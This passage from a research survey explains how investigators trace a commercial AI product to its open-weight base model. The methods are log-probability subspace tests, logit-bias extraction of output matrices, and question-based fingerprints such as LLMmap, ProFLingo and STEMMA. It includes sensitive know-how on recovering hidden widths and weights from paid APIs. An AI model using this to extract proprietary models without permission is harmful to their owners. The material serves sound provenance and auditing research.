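The two models' answers are very similar, but "indistinguishable" is too strong. The figure of 0.140 comes from half-samples, and smaller samples differ more by chance. If Bruckner compared the full samples of Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, as the method describes, 0.141 probably includes a small real difference. The scorer in Parikh's audit could also tell the two apart. It correctly identified all nine endpoints offering Qwen3 235B, even though Palmyra X5 was on the list. In each case, the correct model outscored the next candidate by at least 1.79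 natural-log units per question, a factor of about six.

Writer's account of Palmyra X5 conflicts with the claim that it was built on Qwen. In Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company says that the model is "not dependent on or derived from any model" and that it pretrained the model itself on 4 trillion tokens. It describes a model with 456 billion weights, about 50 billion active at a time. Qwen3 235B has 235 billion weights, with 22 billion active, and ordinary fine-tuning cannot turn it into a model of the size Writer describes.

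The model that Writer launched in April 2025 could not have started from a checkpoint released that July. It could have started from an earlier Qwen model, or the endpoint that the two studies tested in 2026 could have served a different model from the one launched. OpenRouter's listing dates from January 2026, when the July checkpoint was already available.

Palmyra X5's answers could resemble Qwen's even if it has no Qwen weights. Writer could have trained it on text that Qwen models wrote, or both companies could have used similar examples for supervised fine-tuning. Amazon's *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window* (2025) says that Writer used synthetic data, though Writer told Stanford that this data came from a model developed internally. Hidden instructions may also have changed the answers. Parikh found that a one-line question used 243 input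 tokens on Palmyra X5, compared with 12 on GPT-4o, so the service probably adds a lot of text. That text would have to make Palmyra's answers resemble Qwen's on two sets of questions, so it seems less likely to be the whole explanation.

Writer has built other models on open weights. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) report in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* that Palmyra x6, X5's successor, is a fine-tune of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. *Announcing Palmyra mini*, published on Hugging Face, says that a set of small Writer models all use base models with the Qwen architecture. These disclosures make it more plausible that Writer would build on a Qwen model, but they are not evidence that it did so for X5, and x6's base comes from a different company than Qwen does.

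Palmyra x6 would be a useful test of these methods because its parent is known to be GLM-5.2, but neither Bruckner nor Parikh tested it. During fine-tuning, Du and colleagues penalised the model whenever its probabilities on the training answers moved away from those of a frozen copy of GLM-5.2. They also used a small dataset and a low learning rate to keep the two models close. If one-word answers can reveal a parent, Palmyra x6 should be among the easier cases.

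For Palmyra X5, the evidence supports a close relationship between the Qwen checkpoint and whatever the endpoint served in 2026, but it doesn't establish that one model's weights came from the other. Being nearest neighbours is symmetrical, so it can't show which model came first. Neither study reports comparing the two endpoints' token counts on a long and varied set of texts, which would at least test whether they share a tokenizer.

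## What more do log-probabilities reveal?

Log-probabilities directly give an investigator the probabilities they would otherwise have to estimate by counting answers. If Clausewright answers "heads" to 80% of requests for a coin flip, an estimate from 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. An endpoint that returns log-probabilities gives the probability in one response, as −0.22, the natural log of 0.8. With enough log-probabilities, an investigator can also test whether the hidden model's last layer is the same as a candidate's, which can be much stronger evidence than similar answers.

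### Many scores from a few numbers

A typical language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the final hidden state h. It then multiplies h by a fixed *output matrix* W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get a score, or logit, for each token. The list of logits is z = Wh. In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the model computes 128,256 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

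The scores therefore can't vary freely. For example, a model with three tokens and a single hidden number h, whose output matrix is the column (1, 2, 4), always has logits (h, 2h, 4h). On a graph with one axis per token, these logits all lie on one line. A model with the column (1, 3, 2) has a different line. Llama 3.1 8B's logits lie in a *subspace*, a flat region, with 4,096 dimensions inside a space of 128,256 dimensions. The output matrix W alone determines which subspace it is.

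Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every score, so the gaps between scores stay the same. When h is 1, the imaginary model's logits are 1, 2 and 4, and its log-probabilities are −3.17, −2.17 and −0.17, so the second gap is still twice the first. The subtraction adds at most one dimension. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) also states this limit. Llama 3.1 8B's log-probabilities therefore occupy at most 4,097 dimensions, and every genuine output must satisfy at least 124,159 independent equations.

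Two models trained separately are extremely unlikely to have the same subspace. An investigator with a full list of log-probabilities from the deployed model can therefore calculate whether a candidate's output matrix W could have produced it from any hidden state h. The investigator doesn't need to know the vendor's undisclosed instructions, because these affect h but not W.

The test can distinguish neighbouring checkpoints of the same model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, tried it on checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small open model. An output from training step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's subspace, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it.

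### What fine-tuning changes

If Clausewright's maker trained an adapter only on the attention layers, the hidden states and answers would change, but the model would still multiply every hidden state by Qwen's output matrix. Its subspace would therefore be the same as Qwen's. A rank-16 adapter on the output matrix could add at most 16 new dimensions to the subspace. Full fine-tuning can change every number in the matrix and so tilt the whole subspace.

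Finlayson and colleagues used this reasoning to interpret changes in a service over time:

| Change in the logits | Change in the subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No update |
| Yes | None | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
| Yes | A few dimensions | Adapter on the output matrix |
| Yes | Throughout | Full fine-tuning |

The same reasoning applies to a base and its derivative, except that a completely different subspace could also mean the models are unrelated. Finlayson and colleagues call the test one-sided for this reason. A match is strong evidence that a product uses a particular open model, but a vendor can avoid a match with slight fine-tuning.

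In *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Yang and Wu (2024) trained adapters of ranks 16, 32 and 64 for Google's Gemma on two datasets, then collected 300 full outputs from each resulting model. Gemma has 2,048 numbers in its hidden state and a vocabulary of 256,000. The table shows the logits' average distance from Gemma's subspace and the number of dimensions the probabilities added to it.

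| Model | Average distance | Added dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 0.00008 | 1 |
| Gemma with an adapter on the attention layers | 0.00007 to 0.00011 | 1 |
| Gemma with an adapter on the output matrix | 670,000 to 760,000 | 11 to 22 |
| A model the paper calls Gemma-2 | 550,000 | 300 |

The one added dimension in the first two rows comes from the conversion to probabilities. Distance works very well when the output matrix is unchanged, but it fails when the adapter is on that matrix, because those derivatives were further from Gemma than Gemma-2 was. Counting added dimensions corrects this error. The derivatives added at most 22 dimensions, while Gemma-2 added the maximum that 300 outputs could show. With 3,000 outputs, Gemma-2 added 2,052, about as many as a separate model of that width would.

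Yang and Wu conclude that Gemma-2 had either undergone extensive fine-tuning or been trained from scratch. The test can't distinguish these explanations, although only the first would mean that Gemma-2 descends from an earlier model. The experiment also included no derivative known to be fully fine-tuned. Composer 2 might well look unrelated to its base, Kimi K2.5, because its maker continued the base model's pretraining.

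A match shows that two models share an output matrix, but not which model came first. Both may also be derivatives of a third model, the base whose matrix they kept. For Clausewright, a match could still identify the base more precisely than token counts can, because Qwen2.5 models of several sizes share a tokenizer, while an output matrix can be specific to one release.

### Building a full list from a few values

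Some services that return only the top few log-probabilities also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, to make the model use certain words more or less often. A large bias can push an unlikely token into the returned few, and the customer can subtract the bias because they chose its size. A token that appears in every response puts the values on a common scale. The customer can therefore recover the full list in pieces by repeating the request with the same text.

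Two teams published this approach in March 2024. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) tested it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The team found the *width*, the number of values in the hidden state, by collecting outputs until new outputs stopped adding dimensions.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
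|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the team not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the team recovered the matrix itself, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns, which doesn't affect the subspace.

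Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the measurement. They did not confirm this guess, and it is a large correction to base on a convention.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to Carlini and colleagues' work, and OpenAI has retired the three models whose widths the team published. But the underlying mathematics still applies to any model with this kind of last layer.

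Width alone is weak evidence of a model's base. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it, so a clear mismatch counts against a candidate, but many unrelated models have the same width. When Carlini and colleagues tested their method on open models, they measured 4,096 for both Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 7B, which come from different developers. They also made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768, which shows that a vendor can fake the width.

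An investigator looking for an open base has an easier task than either team did. The candidates' output matrices are public, so the investigator doesn't need to reconstruct the hidden model's subspace. One list of log-probabilities is enough to test a candidate if the list is longer than the number of dimensions the candidate allows. For Llama 3.1 8B, that means more than 4,097 values for the same position in the same text. A list of 20 values would prove nothing, because the model's 4,096 hidden numbers could be adjusted to fit them.

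Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, if each response contains five values, getting a full output from a model with a width of 4,096 takes about 800 requests once its subspace is known. Without the subspace, they estimated at least 20,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Testing a public candidate should take slightly more than 800 requests, because the investigator needs some extra values to check the fit.

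### A second constraint on the same outputs

In nearly all current language models, the last layer also restricts genuine outputs to one particular ellipse within the subspace. These models *normalize* the hidden state just before the output matrix, which means they rescale it to a fixed length. The rescaled states therefore lie on a sphere, and multiplying them by the output matrix stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions.

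In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces, so the subspace test could not separate them. They then reversed each candidate's last steps and checked whether the result had the right length. The true source always fitted best, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final Olmo 2 model from the checkpoint just before it.

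The "forgery-resistant" in the title applies to closed models. Working out the ellipse of a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 8.4 million full outputs. For gpt-3.5-turbo, collecting the outputs would cost over $150,000 at September 2025 prices. For a typical model with 70 billion weights, the calculation would take thousands of years, according to a rough extrapolation from much smaller models. An open base has no such protection, because anyone can compute its ellipse from the downloaded file.

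The ellipse is more specific than the subspace because it also depends on the weights of the final normalization step, but it is no more durable. An adapter on the attention layers leaves it intact, but retraining the last layers changes it, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to remove. A match can confirm that a product kept a candidate's last layers exactly, but a mismatch can't rule out descent from that candidate, since the vendor may have retrained those layers.

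### Who still returns log-probabilities

The largest American developers have mostly stopped returning log-probabilities for their newer models. Google launched the feature for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether the feature's absence was a bug and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

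xAI's *Inference API* reference says that Grok 4.20 and newer models ignore requests for the most likely tokens' log-probabilities. In Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models, the log-probability field is always empty, according to the company's compatibility page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less clear. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, users found that GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4 all returned a log-probability for the chosen token when reasoning was turned off. One user got a server error when requesting two or more alternatives from every model tested except GPT-5.1, but another user later successfully requested 20 from GPT-5.4. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned log-probabilities since o1-preview. These threads don't establish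 what later OpenAI and Google models return.

Hosts of open-weight models matter more here because the hidden derivatives are built on those models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried all 813 endpoints then on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure gave five values per token, xAI gave eight, and the others gave 20. The models included Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral models.

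That count is about a year old, and xAI has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. The count also doesn't show how many of the endpoints accept a bias, which the investigator needs to build a full list. In late 2026, the subspace and ellipse tests are therefore practical mainly on endpoints that serve open-weight models or their derivatives and support both features. Whether Clausewright's endpoint supports both depends on its vendor's settings as well as its host's.

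### When the service returns only the top few values

If the endpoint returns 20 log-probabilities and accepts no logit bias, an investigator can still run a candidate on the same text and compare the values directly. Chauvin and colleagues developed a similar test to detect changes in a service. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times because the values fluctuate slightly. They then average each token's log-probability and measure how far the averages have moved.

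The team tried the test on 290 altered copies of five open models. The test scored an altered copy as more different than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' text-based test. In the most sensitive cases, it detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Adapters were harder to detect because they changed the weights much less. One adapter step moved a small Qwen model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning.

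Like Gao and colleagues' test, this one is too sensitive to identify a parent model. The size of the difference might still show which candidate is closest, but Chauvin and colleagues did not try this. Hidden instructions would also change the log-probabilities, a problem the subspace test does not have.

The method is more useful for checking that a service still runs the same model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on endpoints for open-weight models. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Without such checks, an investigator who collects token counts one week and answers the next week could unknowingly be studying two different models.

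*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tries to distinguish closely related checkpoints using even fewer values, only the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D to multiple-choice questions. It alters each question in various ways, measures how the ratios between these probabilities change, and compares the changes between models on 25 questions. Two models may both prefer answer B, for example, but their probabilities may change differently when the question is altered.

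### When the service returns only text

Hiding log-probabilities doesn't fully hide the logits if customers can still add a bias to a token's logit. A researcher can find how large a bias a token needs before the model chooses it, which shows how far its logit was below the top token's. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind took 3.7 requests per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed when the service returned the top five log-probabilities.

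*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how to recover even the constant that log-probabilities leave out. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of a carefully chosen bias depends on a logit's actual size, not only on its distance from the other logits. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for Qwen3-0.6B in each of three widely used programs for running open models. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the output matrix of a very small model, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, again apart from a mixing of its columns.

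The recovered constant does little to help identify a base, since it removes only one of 4,097 possible dimensions. The main guarantee also requires the service to compute exactly the same scores each time and always choose the highest. Many commercial services don't meet the first condition. For example, Chauvin and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities varied between identical requests.

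The subspace test cannot be run on a service that offers neither log-probabilities nor a logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from such a service, although Carlini and colleagues suggested that other settings, such as unrestricted control over randomness, might also leak logits. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the first token of each answer, but it tests whether a model has changed and does not identify its base. An investigator using such a service has to identify Clausewright's base from the text of its answers.

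## Which crafted questions bring out inherited behaviour?

When an endpoint returns only text, an investigator can still choose what to ask, but most questions don't help identify the base model. Clausewright and every candidate base will say that Paris is the capital of France, while the same model may write a different poem each time it is asked for one. Pasquini and colleagues therefore define two properties of a good question. Answers from different models should differ greatly on average (inter-model discrepancy), and one model's answers should differ little on average when its hidden instructions and settings change (intra-model consistency).

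A question with both properties can help an investigator recognise a model they have tested before. To find the base of an unfamiliar derivative, they need a question that the derivative, despite its further training, still answers as its base does.

### Early attempts at the task

*Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that posed this problem in August 2022. Contestants could send text to 12 anonymous models, which would continue it. For each model, they had to name its base from a public list or say that its base was not on the list. They could use the listed bases as much as they liked, but ties went to the team that had sent fewer requests to the anonymous models.

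The best of 13 teams correctly identified the bases of seven models, using 1,212 requests. The top three teams all worked by hand from public descriptions of the bases' training data. For example, they asked about COVID-19 to find out how recent a model's training text was, and tried prompts in Chinese and Indic languages. They assumed that such traits would survive fine-tuning. The fourth-placed contestant automated the work and got six right. *Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models* (Dhanani, 2022) describes this approach, which assumes that a fine-tuned model shares its base's vocabulary and writing style.

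The successes depended heavily on models with unusual behaviour. Nine teams identified the base of a derivative that wrote computer code and of another that produced repetitive text, since only one base on the list behaved in each of these ways. No team identified the base of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on medical papers, and only one recognised the model whose base was not listed. Merkhofer and colleagues warn that working by elimination would not scale to longer lists, especially if the bases share training data.

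Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, replaced manual investigation with trained classifiers. They took ten base models and one derivative of each, and trained a classifier for each base to judge whether an answer looked like that base's. To identify a hidden model's base, they ran the classifiers on its answers to many prompts and chose the base with the most votes. Some prompts were ordinary text, and others were "edge cases", unusual material, such as a particular language, that appeared in only some of the bases' training data.

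The best version traced eight of the ten derivatives to their bases. It had learned only from the bases' answers, so those eight must still have answered recognisably like their bases. A set of rules from the winning entry in the 2022 contest traced five. But the bases were small and very different from one another, and included a chat model and a coding model. Telling Qwen2.5 from Llama 3.1 is harder, because both are general-purpose assistants.

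### LLMmap

Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap, the best-known tool for recognising a model from its answers. They began with about 50 questions, some written by hand and some by ChatGPT. Several were about the model itself, such as who made it or when its training data ends. A model may make up the date, but it often gives the same one each time. Others were harmful requests, because the wording of a refusal varies between models but changes little with the vendor's hidden instructions. Questions on settled controversies, such as whether climate change is real, also get consistent answers. Questions that mix languages show which language a model replies in.

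A search then picked the eight questions that worked best together. It included some that reveal little on their own, because they separate a few models that the other questions do not.

To train a classifier, the team simulated 75 applications for each of 42 model versions. The applications had different hidden instructions and different amounts of randomness, and some also inserted retrieved documents or told the model to reason step by step. Existing software turned each of the eight questions and its answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network learned to name the model from these lists. On applications whose instructions and settings had not appeared in training, the network named the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three.

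The classifier did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it identified correctly only about 85% of the time. It often mistook the model for Smaug-Llama-3-70B, Abacus.AI's fine-tune of it. This counts as an error because LLMmap is meant to name the exact version, but it is encouraging for anyone trying to identify a base model, because it suggests that the fine-tune still answers much as its base does.

The 42-way classifier always picks a model from its list. A second version converts the eight answers into a signature and finds the closest match in a database. It was trained to give applications similar signatures if they run the same model and different signatures if they don't. Anyone can then add a new model to the database without retraining. This version was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% for models added later. A further classifier, which judged whether a model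 was missing from the database, was right just over 82% of the time.

LLMmap's list of models includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but none of the open-weight models that companies have built on in 2026. In August 2026, Xi sent the eight questions three times each to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, both released long after the list was made. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question, the answer changed between identical requests. Neither the style of refusal nor the format of the answers distinguished the two models.

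Xi's test shows that the old tool can't simply be applied to new models. Xi did not retrain the classifier on GLM answers, so the test doesn't show that the approach has stopped working. LLMmap is designed to find what a model's varied answers have in common, so some variation in wording is not necessarily a failure. But the released classifier was trained on answers from almost no models made by Chinese companies, which make many of the bases an investigator would now want to test.

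Another weakness of fixed questions is that Clausewright may refuse to discuss anything but contracts. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) avoids this by having another model write questions within the service's own subject. After the service answers them, each candidate model answers the same questions, continues the service's answers, and responds to follow-up questions about those answers. The method picks the candidate whose text is most similar to the service's.

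Across 18 different sets of hidden instructions, this method identified the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points above the best earlier method. The right model was among the top three 90.3% of the time, which is often good enough for an attacker. As in Parikh's tests, however, the hidden model was one of the candidates.

### Questions with a planted answer

Other researchers design questions to reveal which base a model descends from. They assume the investigator has the candidate base's weights and can use them to find inputs that base responds to unusually. If the deployed model responds in the same unusual way, it probably descends from that base.

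In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 50 easy questions and chose a wrong answer to each, for example that the sun rises in the north. For each question, they computed a meaningless-looking prefix that makes the base model give the wrong answer. They excluded words that hint at that answer, because a hint could mislead unrelated models too. They then counted how many of the 50 wrong answers other models gave to the same prefixed questions.

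| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Fine-tune for chat | 58% |
| Meditron 7B | Medical derivative | 46% |
| ELYZA Japanese Llama 2 7B | Japanese derivative | 42% |
| Orca 2 7B | Fine-tune for reasoning | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Meta's own chat version | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | Larger model of the same family | 10% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | Coding model from Meta | 6% |
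| Eight models from other families | None | 0% to 4% |

All eight models that Jin and colleagues counted as derivatives scored well above the unrelated ones. They classed CodeLlama as a family member rather than a derivative, although it is reputedly Llama 2 with continued pretraining on more than 500 billion tokens. Their reason was that its makers had trained it on more text than was used to train GPT-3 in total. If CodeLlama does descend from Llama 2 7B, the method failed to detect it.

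A high score can also be misleading. With questions made for Mistral 7B v0.1, the known derivatives repeated 14% to 32% of the wrong answers, but Mistral 7B v0.2 repeated 70%. According to Jin and colleagues, v0.2 is not a fine-tune of v0.1, and they suggest that the two had similar training data, methods or structure. They consider this harmless because only the owner of a model could make such a close relative. That is true for a developer checking whether someone took its model, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know which of two Mistral releases a product started from.

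Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, look for slight preferences between words instead of complete wrong answers. For a chosen pair of words, they compute an input that makes the base model slightly more likely to output one than the other, and unlikely to output anything else. An unrelated model would share a preference this slight only by chance. In a lightly changed copy of the base, some of these preferences will flip, but most will remain.

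The team compared the base model's choices on about 300 such inputs with the suspect's. Some choices will match by luck, so they first measured how often unrelated models agree with the base. They set the pass mark at μ + zσ, where μ is the average agreement for unrelated models, σ is its standard deviation, and z controls how strict the test is. For example, if unrelated models matched 150 choices on average with a standard deviation of 10, the suspect would need 180 matches to pass at z = 3.

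The team tried this on five bases and 693 models that other people had fine-tuned or quantized. Using text alone, the test detected 87% to 96% of each base's fine-tuned derivatives and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the models derived from other bases. However, preparing the inputs for an 8-billion-weight base took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. The text-only test also needs 100 answers to each input, or 30,000 requests in total, which a vendor could easily notice. An endpoint that returns log-probabilities reduces this to one request per input.

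### How answers change when the question changes

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, argue that comparing answers directly is a poor way to learn about models' weights. Two unrelated models may give the same answer to a question, but their answers may change in different ways when the question is reworded, so the team's method, ZeroPrint, measures that change.

They start from one simple unit of a neural network, y = f(wx + k), where x is the input, w is a weight, k is a constant and f is a curved function. Observing y reveals w only through f, which compresses large differences. The rate at which y changes with x is

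dy/dx = w f′(wx + k),

where w also appears directly as a factor. The team compared the two using Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely an observation can pin down an unknown number. They derived the inequality

I(rate of change) ≥ [4 + f′(k)² / (2w² f″(k)² σ²)] × I(output),

where σ² is the variance of the inputs. The rate of change therefore carries at least four times as much information about w as the output does.

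This is a good reason to try the method but not a proof that it works on a language model. The derivation covers one unit with a single input, uses an approximation, and assumes that the observer can measure the rate of change exactly. An investigator with text-only access has to estimate that rate. To do this, ZeroPrint replaces words in a question with others of similar meaning. It then converts the questions and answers to lists of numbers and fits a matrix that predicts the change in the answer from the change in the question. This matrix estimates the model's *Jacobian*, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. The investigator then compares the hidden model's matrix with the candidate's.

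Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, skip the matrix and compare the changes themselves. They take four coding questions, make four versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters, and collect ten answers to every version and every original. This takes 200 answers per model and yields 16 average changes. If sᵢ and tᵢ are the i-th changes for the candidate and the hidden model, scaled to the same length, the score is

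(1/16) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · (tᵢ − t̄),

where s̄ and t̄ are the models' average changes. Subtracting the averages removes whatever happens to a model's answers after any typing error. What remains is large only if the two models react alike to the same alterations.

On the common benchmark LeaFBench, SetPrint scored a related model above an unrelated one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for ZeroPrint and 50% for guessing. Han and colleagues then shuffled the hidden model's 16 changes so that the score compared reactions to different questions. The result fell to 49%, which confirms that the method depends on comparing reactions to the same question. When they shuffled the changes only among the four versions of each question, the result was still 75%. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from how a model reacts to errors in a particular question, and much less from how it reacts to one particular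 error.

### Shared mistakes

A derivative may word its answers differently from its base but still choose the same ones. Zhang and colleagues use this in STEMMA, which asks multiple-choice questions and records only the option chosen. They call the set of questions for which a model picks a given option a *decision region*, and test whether the hidden model has inherited the candidate base's regions.

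The first attempt used 40 random questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a derivative of Qwen2.5-7B, chose the same option as its base on 32 of them. Qwen3-1.7B, which does not descend from Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with it on 21. Many of these agreements are weak evidence of descent, because two competent models will often both choose the correct option.

STEMMA therefore keeps only questions that the candidate base gets wrong. The base must also choose the same wrong option when the options are reordered, and prefer it by a clear margin, so that light training is unlikely to change the choice. An unrelated model must rarely choose that option, which removes questions where most models would choose it because it is tempting or because the answer key is wrong. On 40 questions chosen this way, the derivative matched the base's answer on 39, and the unrelated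 Qwen model matched it on 10.

The full test covered 770 pairs of models, including several Qwen lines with similar designs and training but separate origins. With the threshold set to wrongly accept 1% of unrelated pairs, STEMMA detected 87.8% of related pairs. Four other methods, including LLMmap, ZeroPrint and one by Hu and colleagues, detected between 7% and 19%.

Much of that gap comes from the format of the questions. A base model with only pretraining continues raw text, but a finished assistant receives each message between special markers. The rival methods lost most of their signal when the base received one format and the derivative the other. When every model received raw text, STEMMA detected 89.8% of related pairs and the best rival 81.6%. STEMMA's main advantage is therefore that changing the format rarely affects which option a model chooses. This matters for a product like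 Clausewright, whose endpoint adds its own markers to every message.

Two models counted as related if they belonged to the same family tree, so a matched pair may share an ancestor without one descending from the other. The method also requires the product to answer general multiple-choice questions. The team suggests that other ways of sorting answers into a few categories could work, but has tested only multiple choice.

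Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, also look for stable mistakes, but ask for numbers instead of options. They use facts at the edge of what a model knows. For these facts, the tested model repeats its earlier answer, right or wrong, 84% to 93% of the time, while other models give that answer 44% to 79% of the time. For well-known facts, other models give the same answer as the tested model 78% to 96% of the time. For facts that are too obscure, the tested model repeats its own answer only 39% to 45% of the time.

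The method prompts the model to propose such facts and keeps those the model answers consistently under varied settings. It then measures how often the model still departs from its stored answers, and sets a cautious upper limit, p₀, on that rate. An endpoint fails the test if its answers differ from the stored ones more often than p₀ can plausibly explain. For example, if p₀ is 15%, a genuine copy would give different answers to at least 30 of 100 questions only about 0.01% of the time.

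In tests on 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would make commercial sense, such as a cheaper model sold under an expensive one's name, and raised no false alarms. It is also one of the few methods here that researchers have tried on a very recent model, GPT-6 Astra, for which one check costs about $0.67.

Like Gao and colleagues' test, this one checks for the claimed model itself and might well reject a derivative. An investigator could instead check which candidate's wrong numbers Clausewright repeats most often. Fang and colleagues did not try this, but they mention separate work that uses shared wrong answers to study relationships between models.

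Asking a model about recent events to estimate when it was trained is a different method, and it misled Shrey about Ox Alpha. Xi now ranks such evidence below token counts and declared settings.

### Why fine-tuning leaves this behaviour in place

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning data contains nothing that would change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. For example, fine-tuning Qwen on contracts will probably not correct a wrong date it gives for an obscure battle.

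Jin and colleagues tested part of this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with settings meant to change the weights a lot, and repeating their questions during training. The share of planted answers that the model repeated fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples. The decline slowed after 40,000 examples, and the share never fell below 24% in 240,000 examples, which is still six times the highest rate for an unrelated model. Fine-tuning thus removes much of the inherited behaviour quickly, but the rest is harder to remove. These results also fit the low scores of the official Llama and Mistral chat models, whose developers had the resources for far more training than most customers.

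The subject of the training seems to matter less than its amount. In the table above, the medical and Japanese derivatives scored about the same. But those models also differ in how much training they had, and none of these studies varied the subject while holding the amount fixed.

Hu and colleagues checked whether their method only detected a shared tokenizer, which could at best identify a model family. They repeated the test on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 using only words that are a single token in both vocabularies. Detection remained high and false matches stayed at or near zero, so the preferences must come from something else in the models.

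Hu and colleagues also examined the derivatives that their method missed. These had often become much worse at general tasks. The missed derivatives of Mistral 7B, for example, scored about 20% lower than their base on standard tests. Hu and colleagues conclude that the misses were due to damage to the models, not a flaw in the fingerprint. This makes sense for a developer who cares mainly about good copies of its model. But an investigator needs to identify damaged derivatives too, and a specialised product may lose general ability while remaining very good at its own job.

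Optimising the inputs may also create the similarity that researchers then measure. STEMMA's results on random questions are evidence against this, because the derivative agreed with its base more often than the unrelated model did. However, that comparison involved only one model of each kind, and the unrelated one was much smaller. In larger tests, Zhang and colleagues also found that random questions carry some signal, but that they separate related from unrelated models less well than selected questions do.

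Shared training data is the hardest explanation to exclude. Models trained on the same text may make the same mistakes without sharing any weights, which is one possible reason Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 70%. STEMMA's test partly addresses this by including separate Qwen lines, which have similar training but different origins, and the method still worked well overall. A cleaner experiment would train two bases on identical data from different random starting weights, fine-tune both, and check whether each derivative matches its own parent more closely than the other base. None of these studies ran that experiment; they used models that others had already published.

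## What can be checked when some of the weights are visible?

Shared training data can lead two unrelated models to the same answers, but it doesn't give them the same weights. An investigator who can read even part of a product's weights can therefore avoid much of the uncertainty of comparing answers. Suppose Clausewright's maker also sells an offline version for lawyers' phones and laptops, or gives a copy to a partner that hosts it. The maker might encrypt only the adapter it trained on contracts, or keep a few layers on its own server, leaving most of the model, its *backbone*, in a file that the customer or partner can read.

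The hidden weights matter little for identification, because the backbone comes from the base model. Keeping them secret may not protect the product from attack either, since Tan and colleagues' strongest attack usually worked on adapter-based derivatives, even without using the derivatives' weights.

### From dimensions to exact matches

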